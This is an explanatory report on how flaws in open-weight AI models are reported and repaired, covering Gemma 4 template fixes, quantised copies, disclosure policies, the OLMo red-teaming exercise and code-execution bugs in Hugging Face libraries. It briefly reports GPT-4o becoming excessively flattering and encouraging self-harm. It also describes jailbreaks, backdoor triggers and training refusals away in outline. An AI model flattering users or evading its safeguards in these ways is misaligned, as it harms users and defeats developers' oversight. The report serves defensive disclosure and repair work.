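# Fixing flaws in AI models after release: patches, recalls and the copies that remain

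## What is copied when a model is released

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run, in some cases after accepting a licence. The weights are the learned numbers that, together with the model's design, determine what it does. Developers publish these models on model hubs, the largest of which is Hugging Face. Other people then download the models, retrain or compress them, and build them into products. A flaw is any property of a released model that causes unintended harm or breaks a stated guarantee. When a flaw is found, the upstream developer (the organisation that released the original) can correct its own files, but it has no access to the copies other people have downloaded.

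Google's Gemma 4 family, released on 2 April 2026 according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026), is a small example. Users then had trouble with tool calls, the requests a model makes to outside programs, and with answers that broke off early. Google updated every size of the model and kept the name "Gemma 4", according to The Decoder's *Gemma 4 gets a stealth update that fixes tool calling bugs*, although some users wanted a new number such as 4.1. One change was to the chat template, a small file that arranges a conversation into the text format the model expects. In *Gemma models break mid-chat*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user complained that sessions kept stopping. The reply was that the template had changed a week earlier and the user should try again.

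Anyone who had saved the files before the correction still had the old template. Many users had never downloaded Google's files and instead ran quantised copies, in which someone else had stored the weights with fewer bits to save memory. The popular GGUF format packs the weights and chat template into one file, so a copy made before the correction contains the old template. A contributor to *Gemma 4 bug fixes and Research Request*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, warned that updating the program that runs the model does not change the template in the file.

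Each owner of a copy had to act separately. Red Hat, a software company, had its own quantised versions of Gemma 4. In *Sync chat_template.jinja with upstream*, bmbrowning asked to match the company's template to Google's, then closed the request because an earlier one covered the same change. In *Update chat_template.jinja*, bdellabe added nine lines to the template of one Red Hat copy, and had to make a separate nine-line request for a second copy. A change log kept by the security company Palo Alto Networks shows that Unsloth, a company that makes tools for running models on personal computers, also put Google's template into its files by hand.

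Google also offers one Gemma 4 model as a service, described in Google Cloud's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT*. A model that users reach only through a service is a hosted model, and its operator can change it for all of them at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and the company went back to the previous one. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. It could stop distributing the model, but the copies people had already downloaded would still work.

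### The parts of a release

A release is a folder, usually a repository on a hub, containing files that serve different purposes. Each unchanging snapshot of that folder is called a revision.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Weights | Hold the numbers the model learned in training; by far the largest files |
| Architecture and configuration | Define the network in which the weights sit: how many layers, how many attention heads, how large a vocabulary |
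| Tokenizer | Cuts text into numbered pieces (tokens) for the model and turns its output back into text |
| Chat template | Arranges instructions, messages and tool results into one text, with the markers the model saw in training |
| Loading code | Reads the files into memory and builds the network from them |
| Documentation | States the intended use, known limits, licence and origin, mostly in a "model card" |

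A model's weights and configuration have to match. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) records that the French company Mistral changed both when it moved its 7B base model from version 0.1 to 0.2. Mistral raised one setting for how the model encodes the position of words from 10,000 to 1,000,000 and removed a 4,096-token attention window. A user who combined the new weights with the old configuration would be running a model that Mistral never released.

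An error in the chat template can break a model whose weights are sound. Gemma 4 writes its tool calls in its own notation, while most surrounding software stores them as JSON, a common text format for structured data. *fix*, a request by the user lucianommartins to change the repository of one of the smaller Gemma 4 models, lists several faults in the template. If a tool's arguments arrived as a JSON string, the template produced a malformed call without reporting an error. It also wrote Python's word for an empty value where the format required "null", and it left the markers around the model's turns unbalanced when two of the model's messages came in a row. *Gemma 4 bug fixes and Research Request* describes how such an error can reinforce itself. The malformed call enters the conversation history, and the model imitates it. The receiving program cannot read the result, and the retry adds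 another bad example to the history.

### From one release to many copies

The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters. Google's launch page, *Gemma 4*, directs users to Hugging Face, Kaggle or Ollama to download the weights. After the download, the downstream user (anyone who runs, modifies or builds on a copy) controls those files. If the user noted the revision, that record identifies the exact original. A folder that someone has renamed and moved to a server may have no record of its origin, even though its files still match Google's bit for bit.

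A mirror is an unmodified copy that someone else publishes. That publisher controls the repository, so a correction by the original developer reaches it only if the publisher uploads the corrected files. *Operating-Point Failure* used Mistral 0.2 weights from such a mirror, a community re-upload. A mirror can still be matched to the original because the file contents are identical.

Further training removes that match. A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing one on new data, and in practice its weights belong to whoever trained it. Usually, only a label still links it to the model it came from. Hugging Face repositories can have a "base_model" tag that names this parent, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) used those tags to reconstruct which models came from which. This record is called the model's lineage, and its accuracy depends on what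 owners enter.

An adapter stays more closely tied to its base model. It is a small set of extra weights that the user adds to an unchanged base, so it cannot run alone, and its owner controls only the addition. The tie loosens when someone merges the two by adding the adapter's numbers to the original weights and saving the result as a new model. Snider Virgil did this with Gemma 4 31B in the commit *feat*. The commit replaced the weight files. It also added 43 lines to the chat template and deleted 124, so that repository's template now has a history separate from Google's. The commit description names Gemma 4 as the base, but nothing in the merged weights themselves identifies it.

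People quantise models to reduce the memory they need. According to Unsloth's *Gemma 4*, the 31B model needs about 62 GB at 16 bits per weight and 17 to 20 GB at 4 bits. Demand for smaller files is high enough that localbench's *Gemma 4 31B GGUF Quality Benchmark* could compare 53 quantised files of this model from only four uploaders. Each uploader decides when to replace a file. A copy's link to Google is typically a line on its model card, such as the base-model entry on the third-party page *gemma4 31b it GGUF*. The way a copy is delivered can also change part of it. In *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a user reported that the hub was serving a shorter template than the one inside the quantised Gemma 4 file.

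People who control a file do not always have the means to change it. In *Update chat templates*, during an earlier round of template changes, CISCai asked the owner of a set of quantised files to update them and supplied a script. The owner had made the files on a rented server that was long gone, and would have had to download them all, change them and upload them again. Another owner, answering the same request in *Update chat template*, made the change only when a separate tokenizer fix required quantising the model again.

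Copies are harder to see outside the hub. A container image is a sealed package with a program and everything it needs to run, sometimes including the model files. Nguyen and colleagues traced one sentiment classifier, whose files a scanner had flagged as able to run code, into fine-tunes, web applications and the production container images of five software projects. The image's builder chooses the model file, and anyone running the image keeps that file until they fetch a new image. In a finished product, the vendor controls the model file, and the customer may never learn which model it is.

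A derivative is any model made from another by fine-tuning, merging, quantising or adding an adapter, and it can itself be modified to make further derivatives. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the Hugging Face ecosystem, found that fine-tuned models account for 21% of downloads, models with continued pretraining for 16% and quantised models for 4%. Models at least two derivations away from an original account for 7%. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), an analysis of 1.86 million Hugging Face models, found that model cards get shorter over successive generations and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. A warning that the developer adds to the original card is therefore unlikely to appear three generations later.

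### Four kinds of flaw

Some model files can run code when a program loads them. The usual cause is pickle, Python's format for saving objects, which the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch has long relied on. Reading a pickle file can execute instructions that its author put there, so a malicious model can attack a computer as soon as it is loaded. Nguyen and colleagues also cite work on configuration files that trigger code during loading without any change to the weights. This kind of flaw is the closest to an ordinary software vulnerability, meaning a flaw that someone can exploit to violate a security property.

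Errors in the configuration, tokenizer or template are mostly accidents. Microsoft released Phi-4 with a mistake in its tokenizer definition and a smaller one in its chat template. Willison (2025), in *11th January 2025*, realised that this explained the stray end-of-message markers he had been seeing in the model's replies. Daniel and Michael Han of Unsloth found the errors and published corrected quantised files. Outsiders can do this because they have all the parts, but their fixes may add another version to those in circulation. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, for example, is a replacement template for several generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. Its author maintains it outside the official repositories, where it has reached version 22.1.

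Unwanted behaviour learned in the weights, such as giving dangerous advice, flattering users or revealing private training data, is harder to locate because no single line in any file is responsible. Susceptibility to jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's refusals, is a flaw of this kind, and Casper and colleagues note that both open and closed models can have it. The operator of a hosted model can put filters around it. Someone who runs an open-weight model can switch such filters off and can also train the refusals away. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed techniques meant to resist such training. Deliberately removing safeguards is misuse by the person who does it, but because it is possible, a repair to refusals protects only those who want to keep it. Attackers may also use open weights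 to find weaknesses in similar closed models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted through the training data or by altering the weights. The model acts normally until its input contains a particular trigger, so testing without the trigger does not reveal the backdoor. Casper and colleagues observe that long supply chains, in which different parties modify a model at many stages, make it easier for a single actor to introduce one. In Nguyen and colleagues' scanner data, the term instead covers only hidden changes to a model's architecture. An inspector can in principle see those changes in the structure of the network, whereas a backdoor in the weights looks like any other set of numbers.

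### How software normally gets fixed

Researchers who find a vulnerability in conventional software usually follow coordinated disclosure: they report it privately to the maintainer, the person or team responsible for the code, and the two sides agree on a publication date, often about 90 days away. In the meantime, the maintainer reproduces the problem, finds the faulty lines and writes a patch, a change that others can apply to remove or reduce the flaw. The maintainer then includes the patch in a new release with a higher version number.

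When a software vulnerability is published, it has a CVE identifier, the public number under which it is listed worldwide. An advisory under that number lists the affected versions, the severity of the problem and the version that fixes it. Organisations check advisories against an inventory of the components in their systems, often with automatic tools, and install the fixed version. Some never do, and old vulnerabilities stay exploitable for years, but an administrator can usually find out whether a system is affected.

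All of this depends on a known maintainer whose fix others will accept. Google maintains Gemma 4's original repositories, but each uploader maintains their own quantised files. The defect must also be discrete, something a programmer can locate, change and test, such as a faulty template rather than a tendency to flatter.

Users need version numbers to distinguish a fixed model from a broken one, but Google updated Gemma 4 without changing its name. A higher version number also doesn't guarantee a fix. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* reports that all 289 tensors (blocks of weights) in the body of Mistral's 7B base model are identical in versions 0.2 and 0.3, and that only the parts that handle the vocabulary grew. Any flaw in the body of version 0.2 would therefore remain in 0.3.

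The last assumption is that companies keep an inventory of the models their products use. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research which found that dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked. If a company's product loads a quantised file and its records show only a path on a disk, nothing in those records will match an advisory about the original model.

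## Reporting a flaw to a model's developer

A user who finds a broken chat template can post about it publicly, as Gemma 4's users did on Google's developer forum and on Hugging Face. Knowing that tool calls fail is of little use to an attacker, and people who still have the old file learn that they should replace it. Someone who finds a new jailbreak or a backdoor's trigger has to decide more carefully whom to tell, how much detail to give, and how long to keep the flaw private.

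### Whom to contact

The finder first has to work out who introduced the flaw. If the bad behaviour appeared in a quantised fine-tune, the finder can download the original model at a fixed revision, run the same input and compare the outputs. If the original shows the same behaviour, the report should go to the upstream developer. Otherwise it should go to the maker of the derivative, who can change it. The comparison matters because an old chat template in a GGUF file can look like a fault in the weights.

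Reporting a flaw to a model's developer is harder when the model is inside a finished product, because the vendor may not reveal which model it uses. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, recommend that vendors either forward reports to the model's provider or name the models they rely on and direct people who find flaws to the right policy for reporting them. *Position* (2024), a paper on the mismatch between established disclosure practice and AI security, lists the ownership of a vulnerability among the unresolved problems.

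A developer may list its contact address in security.txt, a standard file on its website, or on a bug bounty platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, through which companies pay outsiders for reports. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and developers often had two or three email addresses for different kinds of report.

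Some flaws affect several developers' models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so a finder who tells only one company may leave the others uninformed. The finder can write to each developer or ask a coordinator for help. According to its *CVD Guide*, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated disclosures since 1988. It accepts reports about any vendor's systems.

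CERT/CC's experience suggests that many of the difficulties in disclosing AI flaws also arise with earlier technology. The centre first drew up its list of disclosure challenges for internet-connected devices, and has since tagged those that also affect AI systems. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the same centre, considers what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. According to its abstract, academic researchers know the algorithms' weaknesses well but have no clear line of communication to the people who run the systems.

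Longpre and colleagues have built an open-source form, also named FLARE-AI, that turns one report into a machine-readable file and can send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. It keeps no central store of reports, which would be a target for attackers looking for unrepaired flaws. Several recipients have agreed to connect to it, but no one has yet measured its effect on the number of reports or the speed of repairs. It also does not yet handle flaws that spread through fine-tuning, so a finder who wants to warn the owners of derivatives has to look for those owners.

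### What a usable report contains

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know which model has the flaw, its version, how the finder got access to it, and where the finder is, since local law may matter. Most of the 12 reporting systems asked only for the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box. Their forms ranged from 7 fields, for OpenAI's on Bugcrowd, to 53, for ATLAS, a MITRE Corporation project on attacks against AI systems. Finders wanted shorter forms than recipients did. FLARE-AI has up to 30 fields in all, six of them required.

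A report on a flaw in an open-weight model should give the exact revision as well as the name and version number, say whether the copy was quantised and by whom, and name the program that ran it. It should also include the chat template, any standing instructions, and the sampling settings, especially the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The developer can then rebuild the finder's setup, which is an advantage over hosted models. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that users of a hosted model often cannot see its version and cannot reproduce a problem after the operator has changed something.

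The finder should also supply the inputs, the outputs, and the number of failures over repeated runs. If a prompt produces a dangerous answer in 3% of runs, a developer who tries it 20 times has a 54% chance of never seeing that answer, and needs about 100 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Without the failure rate, the developer may dismiss a real flaw or conclude too early that a repair worked. The report should also include the runs in which the model did not fail, because a few selected failures cannot show whether the model fails unusually often.

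Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they also need to know whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, because this affects how urgently they must act. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms asked about this. If a model has generated sexual images of children, the images must not go in an ordinary report, because it may be illegal even to possess or send them. The finder should instead go to a specialised body such as NCMEC in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain.

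### Which flaws developers accept

A developer's disclosure policy sets out what outsiders may test, what they should report, and what payment or legal protection they can expect. Piao and colleagues looked for the policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of these, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 48 (18%) explicitly mentioned AI flaws. Companies that provide models did better, with 48% mentioning AI flaws and 8% having no reporting channel.

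Piao and colleagues sorted all 264 vendors into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 vendors, 17%).** These vendors explain how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Hugging Face, actively invite such reports. Another 29 add AI items to an existing policy, and eight, including OpenAI, direct finders to a separate channel that pays nothing.
- **Silent (115 vendors, 44%).** They accept vulnerability reports, but their own policies do not mention AI. Some act on AI reports anyway: Cursor, which makes a coding tool, repaired a flaw that let attackers run code through its AI agent.
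- **Restrictive (103 vendors, 39%).** These are the 96 companies without a channel and seven that refuse reports about AI.

Each percentage below is a share of the times policies named that flaw, whether to accept or exclude it. These totals are much smaller than the number of vendors, 264.

| Flaw | Accepted | Named | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
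| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions in text the model reads) | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 22 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 11 | 27% |
| Hallucination (presenting invented information as fact) | 1 | 7 | 14% |

Piao and colleagues give the hallucination figure as 17% in one place and 14% in another; 14% matches the count of one in seven. With counts this small, one company's change of policy can change a percentage a lot.

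Companies most readily accept reports about data, accounts or their own intellectual property. Many of these reports are irrelevant to open-weight models. For example, model extraction does not threaten a developer that has already published the weights. Jailbreaks are relevant, but companies usually exclude them. Google did so on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that it may not be feasible to fully mitigate the problem. OpenAI argued that model safety problems do not suit a bounty programme because the company cannot fix them directly.

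The sample came from product lists by Gartner, a market research company. It includes the largest vendors, but Piao and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for smaller ones. They also could not see private programmes or count AI reports that companies accept under general terms. The lists cover companies with products, so they leave out the volunteers who upload quantised copies, who are probably even less likely to have a disclosure policy.

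Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related policy changes at 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025, most of them since 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic have also started bounty programmes for safeguard bypasses, which are jailbreaks and similar ways around a model's protections. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute broadly welcomed these programmes in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

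The two agencies set out their thinking in the AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*. According to Professional Security, they suggested principles both for programmes that pay people who find flaws and for programmes that only receive reports. They drew on the NCSC's existing toolkit for software and the institute's experience of judging a public contest in attacking AI agents. Such programmes suit hosted models best, because the developer of an open-weight model can use a report to train the next release or publish a filter, but cannot make anyone install either.

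Finders may also worry about legal action. Many policies include a safe harbour, a promise not to pursue people who test in good faith and follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the 48 policies that mention AI and in 18% of the 120 that do not. Longpre and colleagues note that US copyright rules provide limited exemptions for security research. They also report that only 3 of the 12 reporting systems they examined let finders remain anonymous. Testing a downloaded model on one's own computer is probably less risky because it does not involve breaking into anyone's system, but the model's licence may still restrict what the finder can do.

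### Why model flaws do not fit the software process

Software disclosure assumes that the vendor can repair the flaw. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains why this assumption often fails for machine learning. It cites a competition to protect image classifiers against deceptive noise, in which the winning defence reduced accuracy from 79% to 62% and attacks still worked more than half the time. It also reports that OpenAI left a bug in GPT-3 because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

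Many systems remain in use with flaws that their vendors know about. Lohn and Hoffman compare them to old versions of Windows that Microsoft had stopped repairing, which people used at their own risk. They add that models often adapt to individual users, so a flaw in one copy may be absent from another built on the same base model. A security team therefore cannot rely on the version number to tell whether its copy is affected.

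Because vendors can often do little, Lohn and Hoffman want finders to inform users as well, and to provide working attacks so that users can test their own systems. They considered providing attacks less risky than it is for ordinary software, because attacks on machine learning tended to fail outside the laboratory. That argument is weaker now, because their examples were mostly deceptive images, whereas a jailbreak is often just text that anyone can paste into a chat. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC and the AI Security Institute were warning by 2025 that criminals already bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude.

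### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Any model makes mistakes, so a developer needs a way to separate ordinary errors from flaws that call for action. In an example from Cattell and colleagues, the developer of a spam filter learns almost nothing from one missed email, but a repeatable method for getting any email past the filter is worth reporting. Their proposal, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. The intent is what the developer says the model is for, with measures of how well it should work. The scope sets the model's limits, including known problems the developer does not expect to solve within a year. The developer records both in an extended model card.

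The process works as follows:

1. The finder submits sample inputs and outputs, and explains how they contradict the model card.
2. The vendor checks whether the samples support the claim and whether the behaviour really violates the card. It can ask for more data or reject the report as statistically weak.
3. If the vendor rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data that the vendor will not show the finder.
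4. Once a report succeeds, the system keeps the samples and reruns them on later versions, because a flaw that disappears from one version may return in the next.

This makes the model card very important. Cattell and colleagues note that Meta's card for Llama 2 was extensive, while Mistral's card for its base model was too sparse for such a process. A developer that promises little therefore has few reportable flaws. Cattell and colleagues try to limit this problem by adding common uses to the scope over time, even those the developer never planned for. For open-weight models, that requires knowing how people use their copies, which the developer often cannot observe.

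### The OLMo exercise

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of this approach. In August 2024 the Allen Institute for AI offered its open model OLMo as a target at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports, and the organisers paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. The organisers had written a new model card with deliberately unachievable claims. It presented OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model, and a companion model, WildGuard, as a filter against harmful uses.

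The judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes. They asked whether the problem was significant, whether the evidence supported it, and whether the behaviour contradicted the documentation. The software logged every prompt and response, so participants could not hide the runs in which the model behaved well. Volunteers helped participants argue their case, but the trial is weak evidence of how an independent panel would work because the developer's side made the decisions.

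The judges sent most reports back at the first check because participants typically had only one example of a known weakness. One example is enough to prove a software vulnerability, but it does not show a systematic failure in a model. To keep people interested, the judges introduced a $50 bounty for an interesting single prompt alongside $500 for a systematic failure. So many single-prompt jailbreaks arrived that the judges stopped paying for them at the end of the first day. One security engineer disliked both the original standard and the later change, but he learned to demonstrate systematic failures and earned $2,350.

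The reports also exposed a problem in the organisers' setup. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of inserting a fixed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier. Participants could not see this arrangement, so some reports that seemed to be about the model were partly about how the organisers had connected it to WildGuard.

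A successful report led to a change in the documentation. One participant with a background in policy research showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The model card's broad claims implied that legal advice was a supported use, so the judges changed the card to exclude it. The model's weights stayed the same, so OLMo could still give legal advice.

Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as a gap between what a model does and what its developer has documented, so the new wording in the model card counts as a fix. McGregor and colleagues believe this wording makes responsible users much less likely to repeat cases in which lawyers filed court briefs with invented precedents. They did not test this, and it depends on users reading the card. Anyone who had saved the earlier card would still have the old claims. McGregor and colleagues also expected the jailbreak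 reports to improve the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard, but existing copies would stay unchanged.

McGregor and colleagues also discuss stricter documentation, in which the developer lists the permitted uses and treats everything else as unsupported. This would warn downstream users about a new use before anyone finds a problem with it. It would be a big change for developers who advertise their models as suitable for almost anything.

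### How long to wait

The 90-day convention from software has carried over to hosted models. Cattell and colleagues cite researchers who found a way to make ChatGPT reveal training data, told OpenAI privately, and published after 90 days. The delay gave OpenAI a chance to change the service for everyone before publication. However, vendors do not always give finders a clear timetable. Piao and colleagues found commitments on response times in 65% of policies that mention AI and 31% of those that do not, and some promised only to reply as soon as possible.

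With an open-weight model, the developer may have corrected files ready after 90 days, but most owners of copies will learn that they need those files only when the flaw becomes public. This is the main argument for publishing early. Once they know about the flaw, owners can add a filter, stop using the model for a sensitive task or switch to another one, even if no repair exists. Lohn and Hoffman make a similar case for telling users about flaws that the vendor cannot fix. The flaw is also hard to keep secret when many people need to act, because a finder who privately contacts every uploader and company with a copy has more or less published it.

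The argument for delay is that publication can also give attackers a guide to flaws before anyone has repaired them. McGregor and colleagues warn of this risk but leave open how much to disclose and when. The danger lasts longer for models with open weights, because some copies will never be repaired and a published attack will keep working on them.

Whether to publish a flaw immediately or give the developer time first depends on who could exploit it. A published jailbreak is of little use to someone who runs their own copy of the model, since they can already train the refusals away. It is much more useful to an outsider attacking a company's chatbot built on the same model, and the company needs time to set up a filter. If a particular model file contains malicious code, more people will load it during any delay, so the finder should warn them immediately. If the weakness is in the program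 that loads the files, a short embargo makes sense because the program's maintainers can release an ordinary software patch.

Backdoors are the hardest flaws to disclose. The finder can quickly name the affected revisions but withhold the trigger, so that users can stop relying on those files without attackers learning how to exploit them. But people with fine-tuned copies may need the trigger to check whether the backdoor remains, which is why Lohn and Hoffman want finders to publish working attacks. One compromise is to give the trigger first to model hubs and large users who can test for it, although each recipient makes a leak more likely. An embargo of about 90 days can still give the developer time to prepare corrected files and instructions, but extending it until every copy is safe would mean never publishing.

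## Finding the faulty part and giving the flaw a public identifier

Once a report arrives, someone has to find out which part of the release causes the flaw. The answer determines who can repair it and how widely one repair applies. Correcting a library protects every model loaded with it, whereas flawed weights have to be replaced in each copy.

### Changing one part at a time

The tester starts with a copy that has the flaw, replaces one part, and keeps everything else the same, including the prompt and sampling settings. If the flaw disappears, the replaced part is probably responsible. As with the original report, each setup needs enough runs to rule out chance.

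The tester should use an isolated machine if a file might run code when opened. In *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*, Pluto Security recommends loading models in containers that have no access to passwords or the internet.

1. Run the model outside the product, without the vendor's filters and instructions. If the flaw disappears, the application is at fault. In the OLMo exercise, for example, the way the organisers had connected the safety filter made jailbreaks easier.
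2. Load the same files with another program, or with a newer version of the same one. If this cures the problem, the fault is in the loader.
3. Keep the model but change the file format. Comparing a 4-bit copy with the 16-bit original can expose damage from quantising. If a pickle file runs code, a copy in a format that stores only numbers should not.
4. Replace the template, tokenizer and configuration one at a time with the developer's current files. Many programs accept a separate template at start-up, so this test doesn't require another download of the weights.
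5. Put other weights into the same setup, such as an earlier revision or the parent model. If the flaw appears with only one set of weights, it is in those weights. If the parent has it too, the tester repeats the comparison one generation further back.

Changing the program can also change the template without the tester noticing, as happened with Ollama's copy of Gemma 4, so the tester should compare the exact tokens that each program passes to the weights. If the tokens differ, the template or tokenizer is a likely cause. The cause is elsewhere if the output still differs when the tokens match.

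| What makes the flaw disappear | Who can fix it | What one fix protects |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the vendor's application | The vendor | Users of that product, once they have the new version |
| A different or newer loader | The library's maintainers | Every model, on each computer where someone upgrades the library |
| A different file format | Whoever converted the file | That file and any new copies of it |
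| A corrected template, tokenizer or configuration | The developer for the original, each owner for a copy | Only the copies in which someone replaces the part |
| Different weights | Whoever trained them | Only the copies that someone replaces |

Some flaws appear only when two faulty parts are used together. A malicious configuration file may be harmless until an outdated library opens it, so the flaw disappears if the tester changes either one. It is better to repair the library, because an attacker can easily publish another malicious file.

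### A template error in Gemma 4

Each owner has to replace a part such as Gemma 4's chat template in their own copy. Google's correction did not reach Red Hat's or Unsloth's copies until someone changed those too. Quantised copies of Phi-4 had the same problem with its tokenizer errors.

Template errors are easy to repair because the weights can stay as they are. Someone who can't wait for a new GGUF file can often start the program with the corrected template instead. Fine-tunes can be harder to repair because a model trained with the faulty template may have adapted to its mistakes, and the corrected template could make its answers worse. The owner should test the new template before adopting it, and may have to train the model again.

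### Two flawed libraries

Hugging Face publishes Transformers, a library used mainly for text models, and Diffusers, which loads models that generate images, video and audio. Both have a safety setting that is meant to stop a model's repository from running its own code on a user's computer without permission. In 2026 researchers reported ways to bypass it in both libraries.

In *FaceHugger*, Zaban and Shani (2026) describe two flaws in Diffusers that they reported to Hugging Face on 19 March. Another researcher reported three variants. All five arose because the library checked for unapproved code at one stage and loaded the files at another, so code that the check missed could still run. Hugging Face fixed them all in version 0.38.0. The Infosecurity Magazine article *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* dates that release to 1 May, while the finders' timeline gives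 30 April.

The repair moved the check to the point that all such code must pass through, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026). The advisory, published on 7 May, covers the three variants. It lists upgrading as the only complete fix and advises people who can't upgrade yet to load only audited models and look for unexpected code files in downloaded folders.

The identifiers became public at different times. Zaban and Shani date one record to 14 May and another, CVE-2026-45804, to 20 May. However, the CVE Program, the international organisation behind the identifiers, gives 15 July as the publication date for CVE-2026-45804. Zaban and Shani published their research on 27 July, almost three months after the repair.

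The Transformers flaw had a similar effect. A model's configuration file could make the library download and run someone else's code. Pluto Security reported it on 23 February through huntr, a bug bounty platform, whose automatic system wrongly closed the report as a duplicate. Pluto Security then used GitHub's private reporting channel, and Hugging Face released the fix in version 5.3.0 on 4 March.

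Users had little chance of learning how serious the flaw was, because the release notes mentioned a security vulnerability among routine changes, without an identifier or a severity rating. The record for CVE-2026-4372 became public on 24 May, 81 days after the repair, and the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-29pf-2h5f-8g72* (2026) followed two days later. The corrected code had been visible on GitHub since 2 March, so an attacker who was watching could have worked out the flaw long before most users heard of it.

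The two accounts of the flaw differ on which versions have it. The official record, the CVE Program's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security traces the flaw to a change in version 4.56.0, released on 29 August 2025, and considers earlier versions safe. If Pluto Security is right, a scanner that relies on the official record will raise false alarms about copies older than 4.56.0.

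### What 232 million downloads means

Pluto Security estimates that people downloaded vulnerable versions of Transformers about 232 million times in the 27 weeks before the repair. The estimate covers versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x and comes from the download records of PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. SC Media repeated the figure in *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution*.

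The 232 million downloads show how widely the faulty code spread, but they are a poor guide to how many attacks were possible and don't measure how many took place. An automated build system may download the same library many times a day, while one download can end up in a container image that runs on thousands of machines, so the count doesn't match the number of people or computers that attackers could reach. An attack also required an optional package called kernels, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, less than 1% of the library's total. Pluto Security argues that this package is common on the most valuable targets, such as company servers with graphics processors. Even on those servers, someone had to load a malicious model for an attack to work.

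The download records are more useful for following the repair. Fixed versions overtook vulnerable ones in weekly downloads on 5 April, about a month after the release. Nearly three months after the release, vulnerable versions still had 7 to 8 million downloads a week, about 23% of the total. Pluto Security blames the uninformative release notes. These may be part of the reason, but many projects also keep their dependencies at an old version to avoid breaking something. The records end too soon after 24 May to show whether the CVE identifier made people upgrade faster.

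### Similar flaws in other libraries

Repairing one library does not fix similar mistakes in others. Pluto Security points out that PyTorch had a comparable flaw in April 2025, which let a malicious model file run code even when the user had chosen the mode intended to prevent this. Zaban and Shani also found a weakness in Transformers that resembled one of the flaws they had found in Diffusers.

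In *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for flaws that recur across software for training, running and connecting models. Copied code can spread a flaw, but they were mainly interested in projects that make the same mistake in code written separately. They collected 688 GitHub repositories and, separately, 251 published vulnerabilities from 18 projects. Unsafe loading of model files accounted for nine vulnerabilities in five projects.

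LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift, two programs for fine-tuning models, both let a user choose an adapter and then load it without a proper safety check. LLaMA-Factory loads the adapter directly, whereas ms-swift starts a separate command that eventually loads it. A tool that searches for the chain of function calls found in LLaMA-Factory can therefore miss the flaw in ms-swift.

Dong and colleagues built a system in which language models extract the mechanism of a known flaw and search other projects for it. In a test with 8 known flaws and 20 repositories, it produced 31 candidates, of which 24 were real. Across this test and a separate case study, they found more than 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Maintainers had acknowledged 11, and 4 had received CVE identifiers. These results show that a published flaw is a good starting point for finding others, but the sample is too selective to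 estimate how many AI projects contain a variant of a known flaw.

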